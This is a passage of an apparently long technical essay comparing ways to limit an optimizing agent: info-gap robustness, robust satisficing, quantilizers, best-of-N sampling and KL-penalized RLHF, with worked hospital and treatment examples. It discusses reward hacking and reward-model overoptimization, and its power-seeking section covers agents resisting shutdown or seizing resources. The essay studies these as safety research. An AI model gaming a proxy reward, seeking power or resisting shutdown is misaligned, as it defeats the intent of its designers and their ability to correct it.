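The calculation is more useful for finding the error scale at which the choice would change. At a requirement of $1.5 billion, intervening is more robust if its error scale is below 0.43. In the earlier hospital example, with a limit of 45 deaths per 100 patients, the new rule becomes more robust than usual care if its highest credible figure is below 41 deaths instead of 50. Experts may be able to judge whether 41 is too optimistic even if they can't agree on an exact range. If they can't judge that either, the robustness ranking shouldn't determine the choice.

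*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* quotes a mixed verdict from the philosopher Jan Sprenger. He credits the theory with making caution part of the analysis and letting scientists start from their best model instead of averaging many. But he warns that this model may be badly biased, and that the choice of how to measure errors affects the result and often goes undiscussed. He also doubts the approach for nonlinear systems such as the climate, where the set of conditions under which an action is acceptable may have an irregular shape, as it does for rule B. Sprenger leaves it to the scientists who know the problem to judge whether these objections apply. Sniedovich calls this naive, because he has found that even experienced users of the theory are unaware of its limits.

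### Counting possibilities

Sniedovich's preferred remedy is to examine the whole range of possibilities, or a large sample that represents it. The analyst could then favor the option that is acceptable in more of them, which here is rule B. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this brings back the probabilities that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. They are discussing Robust Decision Making, but the problem applies more generally.

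To say that a policy does well on "more" of the probability distributions that fit the evidence, an analyst needs a way to weigh groups of distributions against each other. If the weights are probabilities, they imply a single probability for every event. For example, giving equal weight to a distribution with a 20% chance of failure and one with a 40% chance implies an overall chance of 30%. The statistician Leonard Savage made this objection to probabilities of probabilities. An analyst who accepts the weights has no reason left not to maximize expected value.

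Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer. Weights over a set of distributions are probabilities only if exactly one member of the set is true. On one view of imprecise belief, the evidence is too vague for any single distribution to be correct, and the right response is to hold the whole set. The weights would then measure how broad the support for a policy is, not the chance that any member is true. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is. Researchers in the field often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct distribution exists.

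The answer fails when an analyst counts states of the world, since only one of them is real. Mogensen and Thorstad cite a 1972 measure of robustness that counts acceptable outcomes. The people who proposed it acknowledged that it is equivalent to treating all possibilities as equally likely. The percentages for evenly spread errors in the table of dosing rules rest on the same assumption.

Such counts also depend on what the analyst includes. With a requirement of $1.2 billion for the moth and errors of up to three scales either way, doing nothing is acceptable over 58% of its range and intervening over 67%. But the range for intervening includes errors so favorable that the moth would benefit the economy. If the analyst removes those, the figure for intervening falls to about 50%, below the figure for doing nothing.

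Info-gap robustness avoids this problem because it measures a distance instead of counting. It still requires error scales, and the proxy theorem shows that these must contain correct information about how widely the errors spread. That is less than a full probability distribution, but it is the information most likely to be missing for a new action.

### Limiting the excess loss at every distance

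Long, Sim and Zhou, in *Robust Satisficing*, propose a model that takes all possible errors into account, not only those near the estimate. The decision maker sets a target, τ, for the expected loss. The loss may exceed the target if the world differs from the data, but only in proportion to how much it differs. As Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, write it, the model finds the option with the smallest k for which

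expected loss under P − τ ≤ k × distance from P to the data

for every probability distribution P. The number k is the option's fragility, so lower is better. If an option misses the target on the recorded data, the distance is zero while the excess is positive, so no k is large enough and its fragility is infinite. Li and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.

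A common alternative, distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the worst expected loss among distributions within a chosen radius of the data. People find the radius hard to interpret, whereas a target is stated in units such as dollars or deaths. Long and colleagues suggest setting the target a chosen percentage above the lowest loss achievable on the data.

Fragility accounts for how badly an option fails. For the two dosing rules, with a single estimate in place of a data set, fragility (k) is the largest ratio of excess deaths to distance from that estimate. If each failure causes 10 excess deaths, A's fragility is 10/2 = 5 and B's is 10/1 = 10, so the model still ranks A higher. If B's failures cause only 4 excess deaths, its fragility falls to 4 and the model ranks B higher. The width of the gap doesn't affect the ranking, so the model resolves only part of the locality objection.

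In the moth example, fragility has a simple form. If errors have no upper limit, an option that meets the target on its estimate has a fragility equal to its error scale, because its losses grow at that rate as errors become large. The various measures then disagree about the same decision, here with a requirement of $1.2 billion:

| Measure | Do nothing | Intervene | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
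| Estimated total loss, billions | 1.10 | 0.64 | Intervene |
| Info-gap robustness | 0.5 | 1.02 | Intervene |
| Share of errors within 3 scales that are acceptable | 58% | 67% | Intervene |
| Worst loss within 3 scales, billions | 1.70 | 2.29 | Do nothing |
| Fragility | 0.20 | 0.55 | Do nothing |

Intervening ranks higher by robustness and doing nothing ranks higher by fragility, because robustness depends on the smallest error that breaks the requirement, while fragility is sensitive to how fast losses grow beyond that error.

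The difference is larger when an agent can choose the share of cases to handle in the new way. Suppose again that the estimated loss is 1.1 − 0.46x and the error scale is 0.2 + 0.35x, where x is that share. Minimizing fragility leads to the smallest x whose estimated loss meets the target. With a target of $0.9 billion, the agent should move about 43% of cases, whereas maximizing robustness leads it to move all of them. The 43% is an intermediate stopping point, but any unfavorable surprise pushes the loss above the target. It also depends on how far above the lowest estimated loss the target is set, so an arbitrary percentage replaces the arbitrary radius. Setting the target 10% above that loss leads to a share of 86%, and setting it 50% above leads to 30%.

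Li and colleagues prove that, with a stated level of confidence, the true expected loss of the chosen option is at most τ + k × r, where r is a bound on the distance between the data and the truth. The proof assumes that extreme values are rare and that the loss never jumps. As the data grow, r shrinks, but it shrinks slowly when many quantities are uncertain. The OVISS agent's view of a patient consists of 14 measurements, and with that many uncertain quantities, halving r takes about 16,000 times as many records. If future cases come from a different distribution, the limit on expected loss gains a term proportional to the difference.

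The model has done well in numerical tests. Long and colleagues found that it improved performance on new data in a portfolio problem and a network production-planning problem. According to *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021), the model's solutions in those studies dominated the ones from data-driven robust optimization. In Li and colleagues' experiments, its advantage over simply minimizing the loss on the data grew when samples were small or conditions changed, and it was less sensitive to its settings than distributionally robust optimization. These results support using the model when data are limited, but none of the tests compared it with info-gap theory.

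### Decisions in sequence, and calibrated fragility

A learning agent usually makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets later. A Markov decision process describes such a problem by the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. In a robust version, as defined in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the agent maximizes its expected return under the worst transition probabilities in a given set. Ruan, Zhou and colleagues consider this too conservative in *Robust Satisficing MDPs* (2023), and instead give the agent a target return that it may miss to a limited degree when the probabilities are wrong. They report average and percentile performance competitive with other models. The designer no longer has to choose the size of the set, but still has to estimate the transition probabilities, and the records contain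 few transitions for rare actions.

*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) presents an algorithm that estimates fragility while it learns. In each round it chooses the action with the lowest estimated fragility, using optimistic estimates of the rewards. This optimism makes an unfamiliar action look less fragile than the data justify, so the algorithm is more likely to try it and learn from the result. That is useful when failures do little harm, but in a hospital the same estimate would make the least-tested treatment look safer than it is.

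*The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2025) connects fragility to prediction by combining robust satisficing with forecasts of the uncertain quantities. An earlier version of the paper reports significant gains over the benchmarks, particularly when data are limited.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) attaches a probability to a fragility figure. It uses conformal calibration, which checks predictions against cases held back from training. If an analyst has 99 such cases and the next case is of the same kind, its error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. The paper applies this to errors scaled by fragility to bound the probability of missing the target, without assuming any particular distribution.

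By calibrating on held-back cases, a hospital could learn how often options with a given fragility fail, which it can't learn from a robustness figure alone. This works most naturally when the analyst can see afterward what every option would have produced. A shop that ordered 80 coats and recorded a demand for 100 knows how an order of 120 would have done. But if nobody has received a new treatment, a hospital doesn't know what it would have done for patients given the usual one, so it has no held-back cases for calibrating the new treatment.

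## Deriving the limit from a budget for hidden harm

Robustness and fragility both depend on how wrong the estimate for each option could be, and records can't show this for an action nobody has tried. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent, called a quantilizer, that needs only one figure for all the demonstrations together, which is the average harm that the demonstrators do and the proxy reward leaves out. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

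### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer ranks the demonstrated actions by proxy reward and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the demonstrations. It then picks among them at random, in proportion to how often the demonstrators took them. With five invented treatments and q = 0.1, the result is:

| Treatment | Share of demonstrations | Proxy reward | Share under the 0.1-quantilizer |
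|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.6 | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.8 | 40% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.0 | 10% |

Treatments 4 and 5 make up 5% of the demonstrations, so the agent takes another 5% from treatment 3 to reach 10%. It then multiplies these shares by 10 so that they add up to 100%. No treatment becomes more than 10 times as common as it was in the demonstrations, and in general no action becomes more than 1/q times as common. At q = 1 the agent copies its demonstrators. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action they took.

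This cap limits harm that nobody has identified. Suppose that the hidden reward I, the part of an action's value that the proxy reward U misses, is never positive, and that the demonstrators' expected hidden harm is at most k. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability. If no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, neither does the sum, so

expected true value ≥ expected proxy reward − k/q

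A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times the demonstrators' expected hidden harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

Suppose k is 0.02 and all the hidden harm comes from treatment 5. The demonstrators use it 1% of the time, so each use must do 2 units of harm. The quantilizer uses it 10% of the time, so its expected harm is 0.2, which is exactly k/q. Subtracting this from its expected proxy reward of 0.72 gives a true value of 0.52. Copying the demonstrators is worth about 0.41, and always choosing treatment 5 is worth −1.

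Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. In Carey's version of the proof, an imaginary opponent puts all the hidden harm on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. An agent that makes even one action 10 times as common therefore risks 10k. Among strategies with this risk, the 0.1-quantilizer earns the most proxy reward. If an agent takes an action that the demonstrators never took, its possible harm has no limit, because that action's harm doesn't affect the demonstrators' average. With a continuous quantity such as a dose, every exact value may have zero probability. An agent that settles on one exact dose then has no guarantee, even if its objective includes a bonus for resembling the demonstrators.

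The quantilizer also avoids the problem of splitting "start early" into five dose bands. It counts a share of the demonstrations rather than of the entries on a list, so the split changes nothing if the bands have the same proxy reward.

### Finding the best q

To turn the guarantee into a stopping point, suppose that the proxy rewards of demonstrated actions range evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction q then runs from 1 − q to 1 and averages 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is

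1 − q/2 − k/q

As q falls, the proxy reward rises at a rate of 1/2 and the possible harm rises at a rate of k/q². The two rates are equal when q = √(2k), which gives the highest guarantee, 1 − √(2k). If k is 0.5 or more, the best q is 1 and the agent should only copy.

| q | Guarantee if k = 0.005 | Guarantee if k = 0.02 | Guarantee if k = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.495 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
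| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.875 | 0.575 | −0.625 |

For k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.80, compared with 0.48 for pure imitation. The exact value of q isn't critical if k is right, since any q from 0.1 to 0.4 guarantees at least 0.75. A wrong k matters more. If the designers choose q = 0.2 and k is really 0.08, the guarantee is 0.50 instead of the best possible 0.60. If k is really 0.005, the same choice lowers the guarantee by only 0.025 from its best value. Underestimating k by a factor of four lowers the guarantee four times as much as overestimating it by the same factor, which is a reason to err toward a high estimate of k.

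Real proxy rewards won't be spread so evenly, but the designers can still find the best q from the ranking. The guarantee equals the total proxy reward in the top fraction, minus k, divided by q. Adding the next action raises the guarantee if that action's proxy reward is higher than the current guarantee. With the five treatments and k = 0.02, the guarantee is −1 for treatment 5 alone, 0.44 after adding treatment 4, and 0.56 after adding treatment 3. Treatment 2 has a proxy reward of only 0.5, so adding it would lower the guarantee, and the designers should stop at q = 0.2. If every action had the same proxy reward, the guarantee would keep rising until q = 1.

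This calculation treats one unit of hidden harm as canceling one unit of proxy reward, so a hospital would have to decide how many points a hidden injury is worth. The designers can avoid that by setting a budget B for expected hidden harm and choosing q = k/B. If the doctors cause at most 2 hidden injuries per 1,000 patients and the hospital will accept 10, q is 0.2, whatever units the proxy reward uses. The budget is a value judgment, and patients and the public can discuss it more easily than a horizon of uncertainty or a robustness of 3.

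### When leaving something out does good

The guarantee so far assumes that everything missing from the proxy reward is bad. But demonstrators also do good things that the proxy omits, such as calling a senior colleague. The benefit of those calls can offset the harm of an occasional reckless dose, so the doctors' average hidden reward looks acceptable. A quantilizer may then drop the calls, which earn no proxy reward, and make reckless doses more common.

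Carey extends the theorem to hidden rewards that can be positive, up to a limit c. This lowers the guarantee by a further (1 − q)c/q. With k = 0.02 and evenly distributed proxy rewards, setting c to 0.1 lowers the guarantee at q = 0.2 from 0.80 to 0.40. The best q for that c is about 0.49, with a guarantee of 0.61. At c = 0.48, the best q reaches 1, and quantilizing has no advantage over copying.

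The best strategy is different if hidden rewards have a lower limit of −c but no upper limit. Full optimization then guarantees the highest proxy reward minus c, and imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average proxy reward minus k. Carey proves that any other strategy guarantees at most a weighted average of the two, so it can't beat the better one. If c is 0.3 in the running example, optimization guarantees 0.70, imitation 0.48 and the 0.2-quantilizer 0.60. If c is 0.6, the figures are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30. The quantilizer does poorly here because the actions it drops could have enormous hidden benefits, so all the actions it keeps could be as harmful as possible without lowering the demonstrators' average.

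If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Any departure makes at least one action more common and another less common. The harm from the first and the benefit from the second can be arbitrarily large and still cancel in the demonstrations, and the agent's departure upsets that balance.

Treating septic shock seems closest to the case with an upper limit, since a patient can't do better than a full recovery. But a precaution that saves a life has a hidden benefit as large as the harm of a fatal mistake, so c may be large. The designers could reduce c by adding known precautions to the proxy reward, or by letting the agent choose only among actions that include them, but neither method works for a precaution nobody has noticed.

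### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on the hillside car, the hopping robot and the pinball game, the three tasks where full optimization gamed the proxy reward. Carey gives the range of q as 0.125 to 0.5 but reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. An "action" in these tasks was a whole way of playing, so the agents ranked complete attempts and learned to imitate the best ones.

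| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | Does the guarantee apply? | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside car | 901 | Position to the right | No | Somewhat worse |
| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | No | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Pinball | 380 | Game score | Yes | Somewhat worse |

Only pinball met the theorem's condition. The true reward was the game score minus a penalty for time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, so the hidden reward could never be positive. Carey expected quantilizers to do best on this task, but they did best on the hopping robot, where the theorem's guarantee did not apply.

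This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a minimum true value but not that a quantilizer will beat imitation. The theorem also covers an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's agents were neural networks trained on samples. At q = 0.01, a pinball agent had about 4 games to learn from, and a hopping agent had 38 attempts. In pinball, lowering q didn't clearly raise even the proxy reward, so the networks probably failed to reproduce what distinguished the best games.

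An earlier test in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) was more favorable, though much simpler. An agent moved around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and a faulty tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilizing agent had a similar displayed reward and a much higher true reward, but its results varied more between runs. Both differences arose because it chose at random among high-scoring tiles. If it chooses evenly, it avoids the faulty tile 80% of the time when there are four good tiles, but only 50% when there is one. The best threshold for a high score also changed with the number of goal tiles, which a designer might not know.

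### Who supplies k

People may still be able to measure harm that is hidden from the proxy reward. A hospital could ask reviewers to examine a random sample of past cases and record every harm that the score missed. This is easier than estimating the harm of each rare treatment, because the sample needs to represent only ordinary practice. Carey also gives a reason to expect k to be small. Good teachers should demonstrate any required behavior that they leave out of their instructions.

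The reviewers would also have to look for errors in the proxy reward's estimates. If the agent overestimates survival for some actions, the excess counts as hidden harm, and k must cover its average over the demonstrations. The guarantee then also protects against choosing an action because its estimate happened to be too high, as long as the error scale of each rare action doesn't matter separately.

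Rare disasters are harder to audit. If reviewers find no disaster in 3,000 cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If a disaster does harm equal to 20 times the full range of the proxy reward, that rate would make k 0.02. If the harm is 500 times the range, k could be 0.5, and the agent should only copy. The designers would need about 75,000 cases without a disaster to justify q = 0.2 for a disaster that large.

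A quantilizer's cap on frequency doesn't depend on k. If doctors cause a certain disaster once in a billion cases, a 0.2-quantilizer causes it at most five times in a billion, even if nobody has thought of it. This is an advantage over methods that require a list of what could go wrong. But whoever approves the agent must still judge whether up to five times an unknown risk is acceptable.

The proxy reward can also be wrong about common outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exact results for a model with five possible outputs. Ordinary behavior has a true reward of about 0.31. When the proxy reward overrates a common output, a policy that departs only slightly from ordinary behavior has a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of about 0.04. If such an output made up 40% of the demonstrations and its score was 0.9 too high, k would be at least 0.36. If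 proxy rewards were evenly distributed, the best q would then be at least 0.85. The derivation gives the right limit here, but only if designers have checked ordinary behavior as carefully as unusual behavior.

When the model's errors are on rare outputs instead, limits work better. Limited departure ends at a true reward of about 0.60, while unrestricted optimization first reaches about 0.67 and later falls to 0.40. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or has a single best point as optimization of a proxy increases. Designers who could measure the true reward could therefore increase optimization until that reward stopped rising. But measuring it would require departing from the demonstrations, whereas they can use k to choose a limit beforehand.

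k must also be based on the distribution that the agent actually uses. If an imitator assigns a 0.5% probability to prescribing a drug that doctors never prescribe, a 0.1-quantilizer built on the imitator could prescribe it 5% of the time, and a review of the doctors' cases would not include the drug's harm.

### Long sequences

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes afresh at each of 20 steps, with q = 0.5, can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely as it was under the demonstrators' behavior. The total harm still stays within twice the demonstrators' total if each step's harm is separate and the agent's earlier choices don't affect later situations. But the harm can be much greater if it comes from the combination of actions. For instance, one large sale of shares may be harmless even if repeating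 it every day would crash the market.

Quantilizing once over whole sequences restores the guarantee, but it leaves little room to improve on demonstrated behavior. Suppose the agent can make any sequence at most 5 times as common as it is in the demonstrations. If it spreads that allowance evenly over 20 steps, it can discard only the lowest-scoring 8% of actions at each step. It could instead use the whole allowance at one important decision, if the designers know which decision that is.

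If the hidden harm depends only on the situations the agent visits, and adds up from one to the next, the designers can use a less restrictive method, which limits how much more often the agent is in each situation than the demonstrators were. They can calculate the best policy under that limit efficiently, but only if they know where each action leads, and they can't learn this from the records for rare actions.

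### How much optimization the guarantee allows

Another objection is that the quantilizer restates an older idea, which is to limit how much an optimizer can output. If strategies are drawn at random from the demonstrations and numbered, then on average one of the first 2ⁿ is in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, and n bits are enough to identify it. An optimizer that can output only about n bits will therefore do roughly as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. A critic who doesn't trust a powerful optimizer with a narrow output channel might conclude that a quantilizer is no safer.

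The two agents are equivalent in how well they score, but the harm depends on what the list contains. If it contains human demonstrations, choosing the best of 2ⁿ makes no action more than 2ⁿ times as likely, so the original guarantee still applies. If it contains arbitrary computer programs, the guarantee doesn't apply because there was no trusted policy to base it on.

The comparison is more useful for showing how little optimization the guarantee permits. A q of 0.2 corresponds to about 2.3 bits, and each further bit doubles the possible hidden harm. If the most valuable strategy appears in one demonstration in a million, the agent needs a q of about one in a million, or 20 bits, to choose it reliably. By the formula √(2k), that q is best only if k is about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

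*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, rejects quantilizers on the grounds that they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, would significantly reduce its performance, and are unlikely to provide enough safety to justify that loss. That seems right where the aim is to discover something people almost never do, as AlphaZero did. The loss can be small where good actions are already fairly common. In the running example, the 0.2-quantilizer gives up only a tenth of the highest available proxy reward.

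### Power-seeking

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that weaker optimization isn't enough by itself to make agents less inclined to gain power or resist being shut down, though some researchers had hoped it would be. They describe a Pac-Man game that can end in death, a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, four give the highest value to the cherry or the apple, which both require survival. Staying alive keeps more outcomes available, so more goals favor it. They prove similar tendencies for agents that maximize, minimize or satisfice, and for quantilizers.

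Their result for quantilizers assumes a base distribution that gives every outcome the same probability. Demonstrations are different, because people may rarely do the things that would give an agent power. Suppose one recorded plan in 10,000 involves taking control of resources without permission. A 0.1-quantilizer will choose such a plan at most once in 1,000 times, however many goals the plan would serve. MIRI makes the same argument about an agent that might build a maximizer to do its work. A satisficer could build one, since a maximizer would easily meet the satisficer's target, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if its demonstrators rarely did.

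This reply fails when q is very small, because at q = 0.0001 the agent could choose the one plan in 10,000 every time. It also fails if the agent can gain power through a long series of steps that each look ordinary. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose changing the objective instead. Their agent would aim to increase, but not fully maximize, a measure of people's long-term power that accounts for inequality and risk. They cautiously suggest this may be safer than giving an agent a direct utility function, but it relies on the measure being right, whereas a quantilizer relies on its demonstrators.

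### Attempts to build such agents

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment in a discussion hosted by Forethought calls training one an open problem. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests suitably conditioning a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data, and then sampling from it. A language model trained on human writing could supply the base distribution this way.

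Best-of-N sampling is a simple approximation of a quantilizer that developers already use with language models. The model generates N answers, and a learned reward model picks the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than N times as likely, so the expected hidden harm is at most N times k. The agent gives up some proxy reward compared with an exact quantilizer, because the best of a few samples may not be very good. With k = 0.02 and evenly distributed proxy rewards, the best choice is N = 6, which guarantees an expected reward of about 0.74 after subtracting hidden harm, compared with 0.80 for the exact quantilizer.

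*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a penalty to best-of-N for answers that are unlike the model's typical ones, since the reward model may be accurate only on typical answers. If the penalty is at least as large as the overestimate wherever the reward model overestimates the reward, the reduced score never exceeds the true reward. But the designers must choose the strength of the penalty, so the method again depends on a number that has no clear meaning to the people affected.

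*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) addresses doubt about whether the reference policy itself is safe. The designers have several models and believe that at least a certain number are safe, but don't know which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and compares the probabilities that all the models give to that output. With three models, two of them assumed safe, it accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If the models give an output probabilities of 10%, 8% and 0.01%, the chance of acceptance is about 67%. If one model gives it 10% and the other two give it 0.01%, the chance is about 0.3%. After a set number of rejections, the algorithm gives no answer. It makes outputs safer by keeping them closer to what the models agree on, so it can protect a quantilizer's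 starting point, but it doesn't look for better actions.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to deriving a limit from a harm budget. The user sets the largest acceptable expected loss, α, such as a 5% rate of safety violations. The agent has records of what a safe policy did and whether each action violated the safety constraint. It uses some of these records to train a new policy and the rest to set β. Like 1/q, β caps how much more likely the new policy may make any action than the safe policy does.

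If the safe policy violates the constraint 1% of the time, a quantilizer's worst-case reasoning allows a cap of 5, but the records may justify a higher one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are violations, and the new policy makes each of those 10 actions half as likely. Weighting each violation by the ratio of its new probability to its old one gives an estimated violation rate of 0.5%, even if some harmless actions have become 50 times as likely.

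Picking the boldest policy whose estimated risk looks acceptable would favor policies whose risk happens to be underestimated in the records. Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the safe policy and raise the cap only while every cap tried so far meets the tolerance, after adjusting for the limited data. They prove that the resulting policy keeps risk within α on average, provided the procedure meets certain stability conditions. They tested their methods on medical question answering, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit on risk could improve the results because the agent wasted fewer trials on molecules that nobody could make.

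The user no longer has to guess k or choose q, and people outside the project can understand α. But the records must show when a violation occurred, and the environment must stay the same. A hospital could control recorded injuries this way, but it would still need an estimate of k for harms that nobody has recorded.

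## Limiting departure with a penalty on divergence

Developers of language models usually penalize departure instead of capping it. They begin with a reference policy, a model that has learned to predict text and, in most cases, to copy demonstrations of helpful answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase its score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

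### The objective and its solution

The agent maximizes

expected proxy reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy

where λ is the penalty coefficient. Each nat of divergence costs λ points of reward, so further departure pays only if it earns more than λ points per nat. The best policy has a simple form, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives:

new probability = reference probability × exp(proxy reward / λ) / Z

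where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the five invented treatments from the quantilizer example, the solution is:

| | Proxy reward | Reference | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 50% | 36% | 18% | 2% |
| Treatment 2 | 0.5 | 30% | 33% | 29% | 10% |
| Treatment 3 | 0.6 | 15% | 20% | 24% | 13% |
| Treatment 4 | 0.8 | 4% | 8% | 17% | 26% |
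| Treatment 5 | 1.0 | 1% | 3% | 12% | 48% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 2.18 |
| Expected proxy reward | | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Expected true value | | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

The last row assumes, as before, that each use of treatment 5 does 2 units of hidden harm. As λ falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true value rises slightly and then drops below zero.

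Designers can compare this agent with the earlier ones by their divergence. A q-quantilizer multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q. KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of these factors, so it is at most log(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that picking the best of n samples gives a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 nats for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The actual divergence can be smaller, and it is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, however many samples it draws.

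Two agents with the same divergence can carry different risks. With these treatments, the 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of 1.75 nats and uses treatment 5 for 10% of patients. A penalized agent with the same divergence uses it for about 39%, which reduces the true value from 0.52 to about zero. The penalty rises slowly as a rare, high-scoring action becomes very common, because it depends on the logarithm of each ratio.

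### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes with divergence. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labeled pairs of answers, smaller proxy reward models learned from the labels, and language models from the GPT-3 series then optimized the proxy scores. The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

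best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats and is no better than the reference policy at 25. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

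The best divergence for one method is a poor guide to the best divergence for another. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement, perhaps because a model can change its wording in many ways that don't affect the reward. The penalty stopped the model earlier, but at any given divergence the gold score was about the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, choosing λ sets a stopping point but doesn't make the departure itself any safer.

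*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Better reward estimates can remove much of the fall in performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models and used either the lowest of their scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In some experiments they also mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. Both scoring rules eliminated the fall for best-of-n, with up to 12,500 samples. For reinforcement learning, either rule prevented it with a divergence penalty coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. A large part of that divergence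 penalty was therefore compensating for errors that the ensemble could detect.

The most recent extension asks how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With K nats of divergence and M comparisons, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

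σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K accounts for the early part of Gao's curves. Two nats can gain at most 2 standard deviations, and gaining 4 takes at least 8 nats. The limit from M arises because the agent has no information about answers that appear in no comparison. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow in line with log(pM).

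In tests of the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold reward grew almost exactly as the square root of log M. The rule gives designers a growth rate, but they cannot calculate a budget from it because the formula's limit also depends on p, which nobody knows for a real language model. For 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 13.3 nats if p is 1 and 6.4 nats if p is 0.001.

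### Locating the peak

The peak is an appealing stopping point because further departure makes the results worse by the designers' own standard. However, neither the proxy reward, which keeps rising past the peak, nor the divergence shows where it is. Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had a gold model. Designers without one need people to judge answers at several levels of departure.

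Judging answers only at small departures doesn't help much in locating the peak. Suppose a is 1 and b is either 0.2 or 0.25, which puts the peak at 6.25 or 4 nats. At a divergence of 0.25 nats, the best-of-n formula gives rewards of 0.45 and 0.44, so designers would have to measure answers much closer to the peak to tell the two cases apart. A moderate error in locating the peak has little effect on the average reward. If designers stop at 6.25 nats when the peak is at 4, the reward is 0.94 instead of 1. But an average can hide rare disasters, which are as hard to find in a sample of answers as in an audit of past cases.

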